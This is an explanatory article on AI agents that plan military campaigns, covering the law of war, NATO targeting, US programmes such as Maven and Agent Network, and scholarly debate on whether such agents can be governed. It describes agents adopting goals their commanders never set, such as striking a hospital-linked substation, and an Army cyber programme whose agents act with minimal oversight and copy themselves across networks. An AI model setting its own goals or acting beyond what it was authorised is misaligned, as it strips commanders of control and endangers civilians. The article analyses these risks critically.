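# Autonomous military campaign agents, the law of war and command responsibility

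## What is a campaign agent, and which rules of war apply to it?

A campaign agent is an AI system that turns a commander's broad military aim into intermediate goals across several domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) and revises those goals as the fighting changes, without a new human order. An intermediate goal is a step the system sets for itself toward that aim, such as stopping rail traffic to delay reinforcements. "Campaign agent" is a working label, not a legal category. Most legal writing on military AI deals with narrower systems, either weapons that find and strike their own targets or software that advises officers, so its arguments apply to campaign agents only by extension.

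International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. Campaign agents raise the questions of whether armed forces can use them and still follow IHL's rules for protecting civilians, and whether anyone is held responsible when those rules are broken.

An invented case shows how both problems arise. A commander orders an agent to keep enemy reserves from crossing a river for 72 hours. The agent first plans strikes on two bridges. At hour 20 it sets itself a new goal, stopping rail traffic, and targets an electricity substation that also supplies a hospital. The commander's order did not mention railways or electricity, and nobody issued a new order before the agent chose the substation.

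### From homing missile to campaign agent

Military systems differ in how much a person decides before the software takes over. With a homing missile, a person picks the target and the guidance system steers towards it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote international humanitarian law (IHL), defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition excludes the homing missile's "locking on" to a pre-defined target. An autonomous weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a "target profile", such as the radar signature or shape of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly which object the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

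The user of an autonomous weapon still normally decides in advance the type of target, the area and the length of time it will operate. Mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships work this way. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use such weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians.

Decision-support software informs or recommends, and a human formally makes the decision. With a campaign agent, a person sets only the aim. The software works out which kinds of object matter, in which domain and in what order, and when to drop one line of effort for another.

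| System | What a person settles | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | The target, for instance one of the two bridges | The flight path |
| Autonomous weapon system | The type of target, the area and the time, for instance military vehicles on the approach roads for six hours | Which vehicle to strike, and when |
| Decision-support system | Every decision, after reading the proposals | What to propose, for instance a ranked list of crossing points |
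| Campaign agent | The aim: no reserves across the river for 72 hours | The intermediate goals, the targets that serve them, and when to change either |

The lines between these categories are less firm than they look in a table. A campaign agent might send its targets to weapons that fire with no further approval, in which case the whole arrangement would seem to fit the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. If it instead passed each strike to an officer for signature, it would formally be decision support, even if the officer had little idea why a substation was on the list. The planning software could be the same in both cases.

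*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) provides a useful measure of the difference. It sorts AI-run cyber operations into five levels by how specifically a human defined the goal. The paper is about whether civilians who launch such operations take a direct part in hostilities, so applying its scale to military planners is an extension, but the scale seems to fit them well. An order to destroy one named bridge is at the most specific end, and the 72-hour order is near the least specific. According to the paper, existing technical tools for governing AI do not log how specifically a human defined the goal. If military systems don't log this either, an investigator looking into the substation strike would have no record of how much of the goal came from a person.

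### Where people set goals now

Armed forces describe war at three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements and strikes, and the strategic level covers the ends a state or alliance is fighting for. The operational level, between them, is the level of the campaign, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Campaigning* doctrine calls "the vehicle for organizing tactical actions to achieve strategic objectives". For example, bombing a bridge is a tactical action that might help achieve the operational goal of keeping enemy reserves out of a battle for three days. That goal is worth pursuing only because it serves some strategic end, such as holding a province. A campaign agent would take over work at the operational level, unlike autonomous weapons, which act at the tactical level.

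NATO forces use a six-phase procedure called joint targeting to get from an aim to a strike. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, reconstructed it from doctrine, courses, exercises, and interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, on which the member states sit, decides that military intervention is necessary and provides political guidance, a desired end state and approved sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. Ekelhof notes that this guidance is often very broad and vague.

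1. Intent and objectives. The joint force commander, who is responsible for the campaign, turns the guidance into military objectives. Together with the commanders of the land, air, maritime and special operations components, the joint force commander then breaks these into discrete tasks.
2. Target development. Staff work out which objects they could strike or otherwise influence to achieve the objectives, and produce a prioritised list.
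3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists match each target to a weapon or a non-lethal means and estimate the collateral damage.
4. Decision and assignment. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to the components.
5. Mission planning and execution. The component repeats the earlier steps in finer detail, then finds, fixes, tracks, targets, engages and assesses.
6. Assessment. Staff judge whether the operation worked and whether it was lawful, and the results feed back into phase 1 so that the commander can adjust goals and tasks.

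The order is looser than the numbering suggests, since phases overlap and sometimes run backwards.

Most of the thinking about what to hit happens in phase 2. Analysts study part of the enemy's war effort as a system of interdependent parts and look for the weak point whose loss would achieve the commander's aim. This can take many months and may need outside expertise. In Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery, a bomb on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and damages the plant beyond repair, while a non-lethal approach needs specialists who are still rare in NATO. Other staff then check the intelligence and assess whether the target fits the commander's objectives, whether striking it would be lawful, what collateral damage is likely, and what would happen if it were left alone. Working groups review the candidate targets. A board that includes legal and political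 advisers, as required, then presents them to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

People therefore form goals at several points. The Council sets the end state, the joint force commander sets objectives, the component commanders help to turn these into tasks, and analysts decide which object represents which objective. After the assessment the commander may revise all of it. Ekelhof objects that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on phase 5, the moment of weapons release, although target selection begins before phase 1. By her account, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

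Her article predates agents built on language models, but its reasoning applies directly to them. A homing missile or an autonomous weapon operates within phase 5. A campaign agent would carry out phases 1 and 2, and would also move from phase 6 back to phase 1. When the agent switches from bridges to railway at hour 20, it returns to phase 1 without the involvement of a commander or a board.

The human process also has weaknesses. Planning often starts late, partly because it is politically sensitive to analyse the target systems of a country with which one is not at war. Ekelhof warns that forces could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and have to react to events instead. Software that shortened months of analysis would therefore meet a military need. Ekelhof thinks that automation in targeting could erode human control, but could also increase it by improving people's understanding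 of the battlefield.

### How an agent built on a language model plans

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text in response to input. On its own, it stops after each response. Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools (databases, sensor feeds, links to other systems), giving it a memory of earlier steps, and running it in a loop. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a shift from a passive, supportive tool to an active executor.

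Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes a loop in which the model interprets what the operator wants in light of the situation, plans steps, carries them out with its tools, and observes and assesses the results. If it has not reached the goal, it repeats the loop. In the river example, the agent might read the order, infer that the reserves need the bridges, and draft two strikes. When new reports arrive, it might compare them with the aim, find that trains could still bring the reserves forward, and write down a new intermediate goal. It would then search for what keeps the trains running and identify the substation. Technically, the change of goal is a step like any other, because the model generates it as text and the next round of the loop takes that text as input.

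Davidovic gives the example of an agent directed to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It might generate sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when radar detects something new, without new instructions from the operator. A communications blackout might invalidate some sub-goals and lead the agent to create others. Classical planning software could not do this, because its designers had to list the hierarchy of goals in advance. Davidovic is writing about data fusion and battle management, not whole campaigns, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have put such uses into practice.

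*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a campaign agent in one of its five illustrative scenarios. The system receives a campaign objective and assigns parts of the planning to subordinate agents, one each for supply, strike options and intelligence collection. It combines their answers into possible courses of action, remembers its earlier plans, and changes its priorities as the enemy moves, without waiting for explicit direction. It only proposes options, which commanders may accept or reject, whereas a full campaign agent would also act on them.

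Two of the seven properties that Richard and colleagues attribute to agentic systems matter most here. The first, which they call "objective flexibility", means that the system adjusts its priorities to the context and may adopt goals that diverge from the ones it was given. The second is accumulated variation. Each step feeds the next, so small random differences grow along the chain, and two staffs who give the same problem to the same system can receive different plans even if neither has made a mistake. The river order might lead to the substation on one run and to a railway junction on the next. Richard and colleagues argue well that these properties strain military testing, but they inferred this from published descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no experiments to measure it.

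### The basic rules

The ICRC is unequivocal that IHL covers AI as it covers any other means or method of warfare. The main rules on the conduct of hostilities are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the ICRC's online casebook, customary law, which grows out of the practice of states, contains parallel rules that apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Customary law matters because some military powers, including the United States, have never ratified the Protocol.

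Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians and bans indiscriminate attacks, including any not directed at a specific military objective.

Under Article 52, an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a substation's status can change as the fighting develops.

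Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is also expected to harm civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no ratio, and the comparison depends on what an attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual outcome.

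Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack likely to be disproportionate. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose destruction endangers civilians least.

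Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures within their power when they knew of the breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Both articles assume that the subordinate is a person, which makes them hard to apply to software.

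All of these duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups they fight for. The ICRC told the United Nations that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but the people who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for the legal determinations they make. It is therefore more accurate to ask whether a commander can obey the law of war while using a campaign agent than whether the agent itself obeys it.

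### Three senses of "ungovernable"

A system is called ungovernable here if legal duties and liability cannot be applied to it in practice, whatever its user intends. The word covers three claims, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

The most direct claim is that the system cannot comply with the law of war, for either technical or legal reasons. The technical argument is that the software may be unable to tell a troop train from a passenger train, or to weigh a hospital's power supply against a few hours' delay. Progress in AI may well solve that problem. The legal argument applies however good the software is. In the ICRC's view, distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and users cannot delegate that judgement to a machine process. If so, the commander would be in breach whenever no human had made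 the assessment, even if the agent chose every target correctly.

A different claim is that compliance cannot be checked. Richard and colleagues point out that a system may reorder its priorities because the intelligence has changed or because it has misread the commander's intent, and that the two look the same from outside. The agent might have chosen the substation because new reports about trains justified it, or because it had come to treat stopping trains as the aim itself, and the commander would see the same target on the screen either way. Even if an agent stays within the law every time, its commander might still have no good grounds for relying on it the next time.

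The last claim is that no court can hold anyone liable. Writers on the subject call it a responsibility gap when serious harm is done and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Here, the commander had never heard of the substation, and the engineers did not know about the river. A gap could exist even if the breach was obvious and the logs were complete, because a record of what the agent did does not prove what the commander knew. Conversely, a commander who sent an agent into a populated area, knowing that nobody could predict its choices, might be liable no matter how opaque its reasoning was.

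## Do armed forces already use AI agents to plan campaigns?

Armed forces already use AI for several parts of a campaign agent's work, but no publicly described system is known to do all of it. Some software makes plans and some weapons strike without further approval, but none of these systems both plans and acts.

| System | What it does | Does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge, US planning software | Drafts and refines plans | No |
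| Agent Network, US agents for commanders | Recommends options, including targets | No, according to the US government |
| Maven Smart System, US targeting software | Recommends and ranks targets, and proposes weapons | No, a person orders each strike |
| Orchestrator, a US prize competition | Would assign tasks to groups of drones | Not stated |
| ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army cyber programme | Would find and disable computer systems | Largely, once an operator has set the conditions |
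| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Strike targets in an assigned area | Yes |

### Drafting plans for a whole theatre

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, chose the company Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. It is meant to speed up large-scale military planning, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Its first users are the US military commands responsible for American forces in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) quoted the unit's list of uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", the first of which is operational-level work.

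Thunderforge is software that drafts military plans. Its agents simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. It therefore revises its proposals much as a campaign agent would, but the announcement describes a tool for human planners, who would have to adopt a new plan before anyone carried it out.

There is less evidence about how commands use it. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that the Indo-Pacific command would try out its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October digest of a Breaking Defense article, described the system as deployed at both commands and said that planning teams had finished their analysis of a mission 36 per cent faster. That figure deserves some caution, because the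 digest does not name the organisation that ran the test and goes on to describe an eBook by Scale AI, which sells the system. The figure also measures only speed, not how often commanders adopt a plan that an agent drafted.

### From the January strategy to Agent Network

On 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. One of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects", Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In NATO's targeting procedure, the project's range would stretch from setting objectives in phase 1 to the strike in phase 5 and the assessment after it.

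That wording could describe agents that advise people at every stage or agents that run some stages themselves, and the strategy does not specify which. It is clearer about pace, directing officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that do not come from statute. If agents are unusually hard to test, as Richard and colleagues argue, this pressure on testing is more worrying than it would be for ordinary software.

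The US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America (Southern Command). The named contractors are Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

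According to that description, the system makes recommendations. The release emphasizes targeting more than campaigns and does not repeat the January phrase about campaign planning, although the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office kept the phrase on its website. MeriTalk reported that the agents would also support operational planning, under human supervision.

What the stated human role guarantees depends on what counts as selecting a target. If Ekelhof is right that intelligence personnel do most of the targeting, then software that turns intelligence into a short list of options takes over a large share of target selection in her broad sense. The commander still chooses, but from the options the agents put forward. In the river example, an officer might see the substation, a railway junction and a bridge and pick one, without knowing what the agents had left out or why they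 had started looking at railways.

Supervising the agents may be hard too. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence official unconnected with Agent Network said that many offices were starting to build their own agents and that tracking how each one performed was a major challenge. The article reported that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one official's view of agents across the whole department, many of which will have nothing to do with targeting.

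### Turning a commander's words into orders for drones

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would let one person command many autonomous vehicles from different makers. The vehicles could be on land, at sea or in the air, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) says the software should translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution".

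Unlike Thunderforge and Agent Network as described, the orchestrator would assign tasks to other machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the release that troops should be able to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He also said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The release does not specify whether a person would approve the task list before the vehicles moved.

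The broader the orders, the closer this comes to a campaign agent. "Send three drones to photograph the north bridge" needs little more than translation. "Keep the reserves from crossing" states only an effect, so the software would have to decide which vehicles should do what to achieve it. DroneDJ (2026) reported that people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg it would be critical to limit generative AI to translation. That limit would be difficult to keep if commanders expressed themselves as Donovan hopes, because turning a desired effect into tasks is planning.

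### Language models in the war with Iran

The most extensive documented use of language models in combat is in the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and other data on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. A language model lets the user ask questions in ordinary words, and it can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

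CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. We can't tell from these rates how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers can work at once and staff may have prepared targets before the war. The rates do suggest why commanders value Maven, which can refill the list of prepared targets that Ekelhof feared would run out.

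Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and automatically produce new lists within minutes. This connects assessment in phase 6 to target development in phase 2, and it is the closest thing in the public accounts of the war to the loop a campaign agent would run. As described, though, the software revises the targets but not the commander's objectives. Ranking by strategic importance might make that distinction less clear, because it requires some view of what the campaign is for, and the public accounts do not explain who supplies that view.

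Maven recommends strikes, and a person orders them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. Critics doubt that human review is meaningful at such speed. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output.

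An American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that, in a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not yet show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and they blamed human error. Klare concludes that AI's role is unclear. The two accounts may be compatible. An outdated map could mislead a human analyst as easily as a program, but people have less time to notice the mistake when target lists are produced in minutes.

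### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The language model inside Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The January strategy required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and when the war began two days later, Claude was still in the system US forces were using.

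In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide their models on classified networks, according to CSIS.

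The appeals court ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not have to decide whether the law of war permits autonomous weapons. Still, the dispute matters for campaign agents. Anthropic's terms had not stopped Claude from helping to list targets in Iran, where people approved the strikes, but they would probably have ruled out an agent that ordered lethal attacks without approval. Under an "any lawful use" clause, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons would limit such an agent.

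### Systems that act without approval

The US Army is seeking agents that would act with much less supervision, but only in cyberspace. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build agents that move through computer networks and "neutralize" targets, mainly on offensive missions. Neutralising could mean disabling a threat, temporarily or completely, or deleting it. According to the project's public web page, quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In one example from the Army's slides, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the network for other devices and builds a version of itself for each type it finds.

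Markovic (2026) reports in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* that operators could still set triggers that determine what the agent attacks and where. The agent would choose its own route and report back as little as possible. Experts warned that the route might run through civilian networks, such as a water utility's. An agent that broke into a water utility to reach a military server would have set itself an intermediate goal that no operator had named, as with the substation in the river example. It would still be pursuing one narrow aim in one domain. The Army picked a company's bid on 8 October 2026 and planned a prototype for late November. Markovic wrote that October that it was not known whether a working tool existed.

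Drones in Ukraine have already killed people without a human approving the specific target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article calling for a treaty, describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station but had no link to it during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

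These drones are autonomous weapons, not campaign agents. People decided what kind of target to attack and where, and the software chose a target or steered towards one within those limits. A drone that finds no target in its assigned area cannot decide that the enemy's railway matters more and send other forces there, as a campaign agent might.

### What remains unknown

The public record does not show whether any armed force lets an agent revise its goals and act on them without approval. The Agent Network release rules out autonomous strikes but does not say whether the agents may reorder priorities between human decisions. Public accounts of Maven describe new target lists generated automatically but do not say how often a commander reconsidered the objectives behind them.

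Official statements suggest that the US Army had not taken this step in its own cyber operations. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent "assume risk on their own behalf". He was discussing agents that search the military's own networks for intruders. Breaking Defense reported that his command was working out how much risk to accept from agents, since some cyberattacks may move too fast for a human to approve each response.

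Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by December the Pentagon had set deadlines for firming up the plan. The proposal does not in itself show that the command would use campaign agents.

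American programmes are also a poor guide to other countries. CSIS reports that NATO allies use Maven, but China, Israel or Britain may have built their own systems. Even for the United States, the lack of a public example is weak evidence that its forces don't use campaign-planning agents, because the January strategy also speeds up initiatives that it describes only in classified annexes.

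## Why do some scholars say such systems cannot be governed?

The criticism that applies most directly to campaign agents concerns the choice of what to attack. Most criticism of autonomous weapons concerns a later step, the attack itself, and especially whether a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian.

### Target lists as strategy

In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Roff (2014) objected that the debate on "killer robots" largely ignored the targeting process. She argued that drawing up a target list is "inherently strategic", so a machine that does it takes over strategic work. In her view, this undermines existing command and control structures and makes the humans in them redundant. She concluded that the problem gives "prudential and moral reasons for caution" about more autonomy in war, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could govern such machines.

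The claim that a target list is strategic is well supported. In *Targeting Organizations*, a US Air Force study, Schmidt asks whether each theatre commander or a central staff should produce the list. Schmidt describes the purpose of targeting as finding the targets whose destruction will make the enemy capitulate most quickly. Anyone who ranks targets that way relies on a theory of how to win the war. In the river example, the commander planned a crossing. Once the agent lists the substation, the campaign also includes the enemy's electricity supply, with consequences for the hospital and perhaps for how the enemy retaliates.

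Roff's claim about redundancy is weaker. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in many stages, not as a single choice. If so, a force could let software discard objects of the wrong type while officers decided whether electricity should be a target category. The problem Roff describes arises in full only when the software also sets the criteria, as a campaign agent would.

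About ten years later Roff returned to the subject in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law. She had helped to develop the idea of "meaningful human control", and she complained that people had misread it as physical control. Nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, she points out. She defines control as the processes and rules that people create to manage the use of force. An aircraft that flew out alone, assessed threats and picked its own missile could be permissible under such rules. The difficulty, she says, is who holds authority and how much of it they may delegate. On this later view, a campaign agent could be governed even if nobody approved each step. Her essay leaves the limits of delegation open, but her 2014 paper suggests that setting objectives is among the hardest parts of command to hand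 over.

### Four features that move judgment to the agent

Davidovic's 2026 paper describes the handover in more detail for agents built on language models. Her cases are battle management and data fusion (combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture), so applying her account to a whole campaign goes beyond them.

Davidovic says that two kinds of authority pass from people to the agent. One is normative authority, the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices. The other is epistemic authority, the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind such choices. She attributes the transfer to four features of these agents that also make them attractive to armed forces.

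**Initiative.** Older software hands decisions to a human at thresholds its designers set in advance, while an agent can decide when to ask. For example, if an enemy vehicle's colour looks wrong, the agent may recall that tree shade altered the colour last time, accept a lower level of confidence or send another sensor to check, and carry on without asking the operator. Programmers could write a rule about when to consult the operator, but a language model would still have to interpret it.

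The agent can interpret material that fits no fixed format. Drone footage might show four vehicles, a patrol might report a "small" convoy, and an intercepted fuel request might imply some other number. The agent could treat the mismatch as a clue, whereas older software would average the figures or drop some of them. Davidovic argues that this weighing is harder to trace in language models, whose output is partly random, than in earlier military AI. That makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result.

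**Goal-directedness.** In the example of air superiority over sector 7, the agent has to interpret the order each time it reorders its sub-goals. If holding the sector came to depend on an airfield just outside it, the agent's interpretation would determine whether the airfield became a target. Nobody would have asked the commander, who might have refused. Davidovic describes this as re-conceptualising the intent of both the commander and the developers.

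**Dynamic memory** means that the agent's past observations change how it reads new ones. For example, an agent that rated an area low-threat six hours ago may raise the rating because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. The agent can therefore act differently in two situations that look identical to an officer. This makes it even harder to tell a well-informed change from a mistake, a difficulty Richard and colleagues describe.

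### The argument, premise by premise

People disagree about what human judgment in war is for, so Davidovic looks for a minimum that all of them could accept. Her minimum is that human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. She means explanation in the ordinary sense, the factors people would mention first if asked why things went as they did. It is not enough that a human could have stopped a strike, or that the strike would not have happened without a human.

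Set out in steps, her argument is as follows.

1. Armed forces use, or soon will use, language-model agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations. (Empirical)
2. In those roles the agent decides which data to trust, what an order requires and when to consult a human. (Empirical)
3. Those decisions largely determine which target a force strikes. (Empirical)
4. The rules and proposals for governing military AI require context-appropriate human judgment and control. (Legal)
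5. Human judgment meets that requirement only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. (Moral, and partly a reading of the rules)
6. A force cannot justifiably use a system that fails the requirement. (Moral)

Therefore, armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents in those roles.

Premise 1, about adoption, has more support now than when she wrote. In April 2026 Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management product from the arms company Anduril, had a language-model agent at its core. That month GCSP rated automated military planning as plausible within one to three years and end-to-end operations by agentic weapons as speculative. The launch of Agent Network two months later fits the forecast about planning. Premise 1 is still a prediction for campaign agents that also act on their plans.

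Her legal premise needs better support. She relies mainly on the United Nations draft text and on a strategy document from REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and neither binds any state. The ICRC's position would support the premise better because it concerns law already in force. In its submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepts that well-designed AI tools may reduce civilian harm, but says commanders may use AI only to "support, rather than hinder or replace, human decision-making". A reader who rejects the ICRC's view can accept all her empirical premises and still deny that the agents break any rule.

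Much also depends on the word "key" in premise 5. GCSP classes today's agents as "human-agency AI" because people still supply the broad goals, so the commander's order will always be part of the explanation. The order explains why something near the river was blown up, since the commander wanted to stop the reserves, but the choice of the substation over the railway junction is explained by what the agent inferred. Davidovic seems to be concerned with the choice between targets, since she writes of why a force hit "target X" rather than "target Y". That choice is also what matters for IHL, because its rules on attack apply to the particular object.

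A campaign agent would probably do worse on her test than the systems she discusses. She says a strike is driven mainly by the intentions behind the operation and the data that identify the target. A data-fusion agent mostly handles the data, while a campaign agent would also supply nearly all the intentions between the general aim and the final target.

### Can people exercise their judgment beforehand?

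One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people already used their judgment when they designed and tested the agent. Several policy processes have stretched "human control" to cover that stage. She agrees that humans need not decide every step, but argues that their judgment can be so remote from the outcome that it no longer serves its purposes, which include safety, dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible. She argues that an agent that rewrites its sub-goals and draws on its own memory creates that distance, because neither the developers' intent nor the commander's could sufficiently explain what it does. She offers no measure of how much distance is too much, which she admits is one of the most important questions in the debate.

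Other writers think people can govern such systems through decisions made in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explores "advance control directives", prior contracts in which humans would authorise future actions for operations that run too fast or too slowly for human decisions at the time. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose "synthesized command", in which designers encode the system's basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field can override or halt it. *Synthesized Command & Control* relies less on such interventions and would embed the commander's intent and constraints in the system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) adds that intent and policy limits should change slowly while other parts of the system adapt fast.

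This seems workable only for some limits. Software can enforce a boundary on a map or a list of forbidden coordinates without understanding their purpose. But an instruction to avoid serious harm to civilians has to be interpreted anew in each case. If a language model interprets it, Davidovic's objection applies again.

Scholars disagree more sharply about where the danger lies. Annett and Giordano would allow more autonomy in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, but would require immediate human approval when a system designates or engages a target. Davidovic argues that the target is largely settled at the intelligence stage. Ekelhof's account of how much of the targeting work intelligence staff do supports Davidovic's view.

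### Can people supervise the agent, or make the final decision?

Davidovic treats human oversight as a serious objection, and accepts that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. She doubts that such oversight is possible, because the agent processes too much, too quickly and too variably for a person to follow. Any overseer would therefore need another AI agent, which would also have to interpret things. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise agents that supervise other agents.

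Commanders already have little time to decide when they use simpler systems. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI-derived target recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

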